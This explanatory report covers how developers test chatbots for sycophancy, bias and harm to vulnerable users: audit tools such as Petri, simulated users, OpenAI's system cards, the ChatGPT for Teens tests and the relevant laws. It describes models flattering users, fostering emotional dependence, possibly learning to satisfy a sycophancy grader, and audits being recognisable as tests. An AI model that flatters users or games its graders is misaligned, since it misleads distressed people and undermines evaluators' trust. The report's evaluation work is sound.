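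The two methods may still rank models similarly. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 look for any misbehaviour in replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and compared the results with published Petri scores. For the 11 models in both sets, the rank correlation was 0.97. A model's behaviour in ordinary conversations may give some indication of how it behaves under pressure. Alternatively, Sheahan and Carroll point out, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults. If so, the agreement is weak evidence about the severe faults Petri was built to find.

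### How far to trust a simulated user

An audit's result can depend on small details of its set-up. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used the auditing tool Petri to test whether coding assistants would support a bad change to a program when the user insisted, a form of sycophancy. In some audits they gave the auditor a real program to make the scenario more believable. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, this cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score by about 70% for one model and more than tripled them for another. These estimates are rough, with only 20 conversations per condition, but a developer who tried only one set-up could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

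Making the auditor write like a person has helped less than expected. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes sycophancy audits in which a model trained only to continue human text wrote the user's messages, using real ones as examples. A judge then tried to tell the audits from real conversations. When it saw only the first message, it mistook the audit for the real conversation 47% of the time, up from 23% (50% would mean it could not tell them apart). Whole conversations did not become harder to tell apart, partly because the simulated crises developed too neatly.

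*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) had the auditor write several versions of each message, then criticise and revise them. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the realism of whole audits from 10% to 26% on a similar measure, so most were still recognisable as tests.

Simulated users also behave differently from people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with a chatbot, then compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers. The models were too cooperative, giving complete information early and quietly changing course when the chatbot made a mistake, while people objected. On an index of similarity to human behaviour, the best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with one another scored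 92.7.

The simulated customers also rated the chatbot too highly, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings exceeding people's by 18% of the scale. A developer that used such ratings to check for flattery would be relying on scores that are already too high. But the customers in Zhou's study were changing flights and returning goods, so the study can't show how well a model imitates someone who is lonely or delusional.

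Simulation may be least reliable for some of the people whom bias harms. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English. An audit that relied on simulated users could miss problems that affect these speakers, including any caused by the dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues measured.

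A newer approach combines replay with simulated users. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from a real record of a coding assistant's work and has an auditor continue it. Testers could use the same approach to see how a new model handles the next 20 turns of a real conversation about a delusion, although a model would still write the user's messages in those turns.

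### Applying the same methods to images

Developers of image generators could replay real requests too, by having the new generator draw recent ones and checking the pictures before release. The replay would have to include any software that rewrites requests and cover the guidance strengths users can choose.

One picture can show a historical error, but a developer needs up to about 385 pictures to estimate the share of women among judges to within five percentage points. If one request in 10,000 asked for a judge, a random sample would need nearly four million requests to include that many. Searching the records for requests that mention a judge and replaying only those would take far less work.

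A replay also requires a record of earlier use. Google had just added image generation to the Gemini app when users found the fault in February 2024, so it had no image requests from that app to replay. It could have used requests from a similar product or had testers write some, but either set might have differed from what Gemini's users later asked for.

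## Staged release, monitoring and legal duties

Better tests reduce harm only if developers run them and hold back a release when the results are bad. In May 2025, after withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to do both. Its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, give some evidence of whether it has kept that promise.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

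OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including its honesty and personality, as grounds to block a launch, even when A/B test results looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before release, improve its A/B tests, let some volunteers try new models early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

The sycophancy test appeared three months later in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, a fall of 64% (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The two results agree fairly well, which suggests that the fixed test measures something users encounter. But OpenAI did not report how common sycophancy had been in GPT-4o, so the percentages don't show how much remained. OpenAI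 had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If it graded the tests in the same way, the model may partly have learned to satisfy the grader.

OpenAI's A/B tests now measured flattery as well as approval.

OpenAI's public reporting on sycophancy has since been uneven. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has no section on the subject. The company may still run the test, but outsiders can't tell from that card whether the improvement lasted. The card includes a bias test in which the user gives a typically male or female name and makes a request, such as for a fairytale. OpenAI found no significant change from earlier models. The bias test covers only gender, so it would miss the dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found.

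When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, three months after promising better tests, it had no release test for emotional reliance on the chatbot or for its answers to people with signs of psychosis or mania. It created both tests afterwards and ran them on the August version of ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), 51% of that version's answers on emotional reliance and 27% of those on mental health complied with company policy. An update on 3 October raised these figures to 98% and 93%. OpenAI built the tests around cases its models handled badly, so the figures overstate how often the August version failed in ordinary use.

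In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI's mental-health tests measure only whether a model broke the company's policy, not whether its answer helped the user. A model could pass by giving every distressed person the same cautious reply.

It is harder to check whether a model's behavior can now block a launch. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the share of messages that broke the policy on emotional reliance rose from 0.5% to 3.7% in simulated conversations. OpenAI considered the rise statistically insignificant, saw no increase in undesirable answers in live experiments, and released the model. Its system card doesn't give a score that would have stopped the launch. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave reassuring results from real users more weight than a warning sign, but this time the live experiments measured undesirable answers, not just user approval.

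OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block the model's use even inside the company. OpenAI introduced the tests because of Astra's skill at cyberattacks and its ability to act alone, so they are weak evidence that a model's flattery of users could stop its release.

OpenAI has partly kept its other promises. It collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Partners testing a model for "complex, real-world work" are unlikely to resemble the lonely or distressed users whom GPT-4o affected most. OpenAI also promised fuller notes, and it published the test results for its October 2025 update 24 days after deploying it.

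### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic has reported tests of sycophancy in its system cards since 2025, although it had no comparable scandal and had not promised to do so. It also released its auditing tool, Petri, publicly, so outsiders can run similar audits.

Google promised better launch processes after the failure of Gemini's pictures of people. It brought the feature back in August 2024, first for paying subscribers who used Gemini in English. This limited how many people a new fault could reach, but it is still unclear whether Google tests what race and gender its newer generators give people by default.

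xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August 2025, a month after the launch. It reported a sycophancy rate of 7%. For Grok 4.1, released that November, the rate was 19% with reasoning and 23% without. xAI had therefore begun to measure the fault, but a much worse score did not prevent the release.

### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small group, checks for problems and then enlarges the group. Monitoring means checking conversations for harm after release, usually with software. If the developer finds a serious fault, it can roll back to an earlier version.

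Suppose a new model causes a crisis in one user in 100,000 each week. On a chatbot with a billion weekly users, a full release would cause 10,000 crises a week, and a release to 1% of users would cause 100. But if one user in 10,000 would have had a crisis that week anyway, the developer would expect about 1,100 cases among the 1% with the new model and about 1,000 in an equally large group without it. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between two groups of this size by about 46, so the developer could only just detect the harm after a week, even if its software recognised every crisis.

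Staged release is much better at catching common faults than rare ones, if the developer measures them and expands the group of users slowly enough to act on the results. OpenAI did neither with its April 2025 update.

A developer can roll back a model only while it still controls that model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone can download and copy them. Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the sharing site Hugging Face in 2024, but other copies remained, and researchers still included that version in a 2026 audit of gender bias.

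### The removal of GPT-4o

Even when a developer can withdraw a model, users may resist. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users protested that they had lost a companion or a familiar way of working, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, but kept it available to outside developers for the time being.

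OpenAI justified the removal partly by reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Since most users could no longer select the model, this figure understates how many wanted it, and it doesn't show how strongly the remaining users depended on it. Their protests don't prove that the model had harmed them, because people also miss products that served them well. But if a developer waits until users are attached to a harmful model, the model will be much harder to withdraw.

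### ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stricter settings for users aged 13 to 17. It includes monitoring that alerts parents when a linked child's conversation suggests danger. Common Sense Media had already been testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts, so it could repeat the same prompts after the launch. It ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, and concluded in October that the product posed an "unacceptable risk".

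According to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), child psychiatrists judged that 201 of the report's 390 mental-health prompts called for a referral to help. ChatGPT's answers to those 201 prompts changed as follows.

| What the answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Either of these, or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
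| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

With 201 prompts, chance probably doesn't explain the ten-point fall in hotline referrals, but it could easily explain the three-point fall in referrals of any kind. The stricter settings may not have caused either fall, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. Clinicians considered much of the newer advice sound and, in some areas, better than the earlier advice. For example, ChatGPT refused to give a girl with an eating disorder a minimum calorie target and told her to see a doctor.

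The test of parental alerts was the most disputed. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. In the wider tests, which lasted weeks, four alerts arrived.

OpenAI replied that alerts take about three hours to start working after accounts are linked, and that most of the testing may have ended too soon, according to Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026). Tom Siegel, who led the tests, answered that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts, according to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's objection weakens the result for the other accounts. But parents could hardly have known about the delay, because OpenAI added it to its help page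 only after learning of the tests. The delay also would not explain the missing hotline referrals.

It does not affect the age-detection test either. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in its replies but never applied the teenage settings.

ChatGPT also still talked somewhat like a companion. When a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to it too much, it answered "You don't have to stop talking to me", the same answer it had given before the launch. Teenagers can set the chatbot to be warmer and more enthusiastic, according to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. The October tests did not cover those settings, although research on warmth and accuracy gives good reason to test them.

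Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter protection of children, but the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that ran the tests, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. A more important weakness is that the institute did not check how consistently its testers scored the answers.

### Must developers learn from the public?

Some developers argue that they can discover certain harms only by releasing a model. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that real use helps it notice subtle problems, such as changes in tone. The argument is most convincing for harms that are rare or slow to develop. To detect a one-in-100,000 crisis, a developer would need millions of people using the model for a week, and no laboratory could run such a trial. Replays of old conversations can't show how months of using a new model change a person. Delay also prolongs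 harm when the existing model is worse. If OpenAI had held back GPT-5 for a year-long trial, people would have spent that year using GPT-4o, which scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy.

Critics reply that staged release makes the public test subjects. A medical trial that might injure 100 people would normally need their informed consent, an independent ethics review and a rule for when to stop. Users usually get none of these. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist quoted by KJZZ, urged careful thought "before we're experimenting on kids". While a Common Sense Media tester was posing as a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices, ChatGPT interrupted with an A/B test of which of two answers the user preferred.

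Critics also point out that developers could have found many of these faults earlier. In Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026), Siegel said the product had been "rushed to market". OpenAI wrote its test for emotional reliance within three months of GPT-5's launch, and the August model failed about half of it. OpenAI could probably have written the test before launch. Its examples may have come from public use of the model, but the company already had years of conversations with earlier models.

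Learning about harms by releasing a model is therefore justified only when those harms remain after reasonable testing and the developer measures them during the release. GPT-4o's flattery met neither condition. To study the remaining harms, a developer could recruit adult volunteers, explain the risks and announce in advance what result would stop the trial. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the public would still face some risk, but far fewer people would face it without consenting.

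### What the law requires

Few of the laws in force in December 2026 require a developer to test a chatbot for manipulation or bias before release.

| Rule | Applied since | Testing beforehand | Monitoring afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative techniques | February 2025 | Not required | Not required |
| EU duties for the most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025 | Required | Required, with reports of serious incidents |
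| New York State's law on AI companions | November 2025 | Not required | Must detect signs of suicidal thoughts |
| California's law on companion chatbots | January 2026 | Not required | Must have a suicide protocol and report on it yearly from July 2027 |
| New York City's law on automated hiring | July 2023 | Independent bias audit before use | New audit every year |

The EU AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that harmfully exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The significant harm requirement excludes much of the manipulation researchers have measured. A companion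 app that hints at a secret to keep someone chatting for another minute is manipulating them but probably isn't breaking the law. A regulator would have a stronger case if the same tactic kept a suicidal user from seeking help.

The Act's duties for the most powerful models are more relevant to testing. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four severe risks that they must assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and similar weapons. The manipulation category mainly covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Flattery that harms individual lonely users fits this description poorly, and a companion app built on a small model falls outside these duties.

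Developers' own frameworks for severe risks have a similar gap. In April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework. It planned to handle it instead through rules for model conduct, limits on political use and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold that September for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour on a harmful scale. Neither framework was designed for a model that flatters people when nobody is misusing it, so OpenAI's change probably did not cause the April failure. OpenAI's usage policies don't fill the gap, because they forbid customers to manipulate people but don't govern how the model treats those customers.

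The AI companion laws of New York and California require operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services. New York also requires operators to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California requires similar reminders, with a suggestion to take a break, for users known to be minors. The referrals are likely to matter more than the reminders. According to Engadget, OpenAI said that fewer than 2% of its teenage users spent more than three consecutive hours on ChatGPT, so few teenagers would see a three-hour reminder. Cheng and colleagues also found that flattery was just as effective when people knew it came from an AI system.

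In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. The orders are part of a study, so they do not accuse the companies of breaking the law or require new tests.

Rules on hiring come closest to the audits that researchers run. New York City requires employers to publish each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selected 50% of Black applicants and 38% of white applicants, the ratio for white applicants would be 0.76. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, but other discrimination laws still apply. Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment since January 2026 but does not require an audit. The EU AI Act will require developers of hiring systems to test them and control for bias, but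 those duties did not yet apply in December 2026.

There is little public evidence of enforcement, and much of it involves older laws. Italy fined Replika's developer under data-protection law, and the American states suing OpenAI rely largely on general consumer-protection and negligence rules. New York City's hiring law shows that a testing duty may achieve little without inspections. State auditors reported in December 2025 that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.
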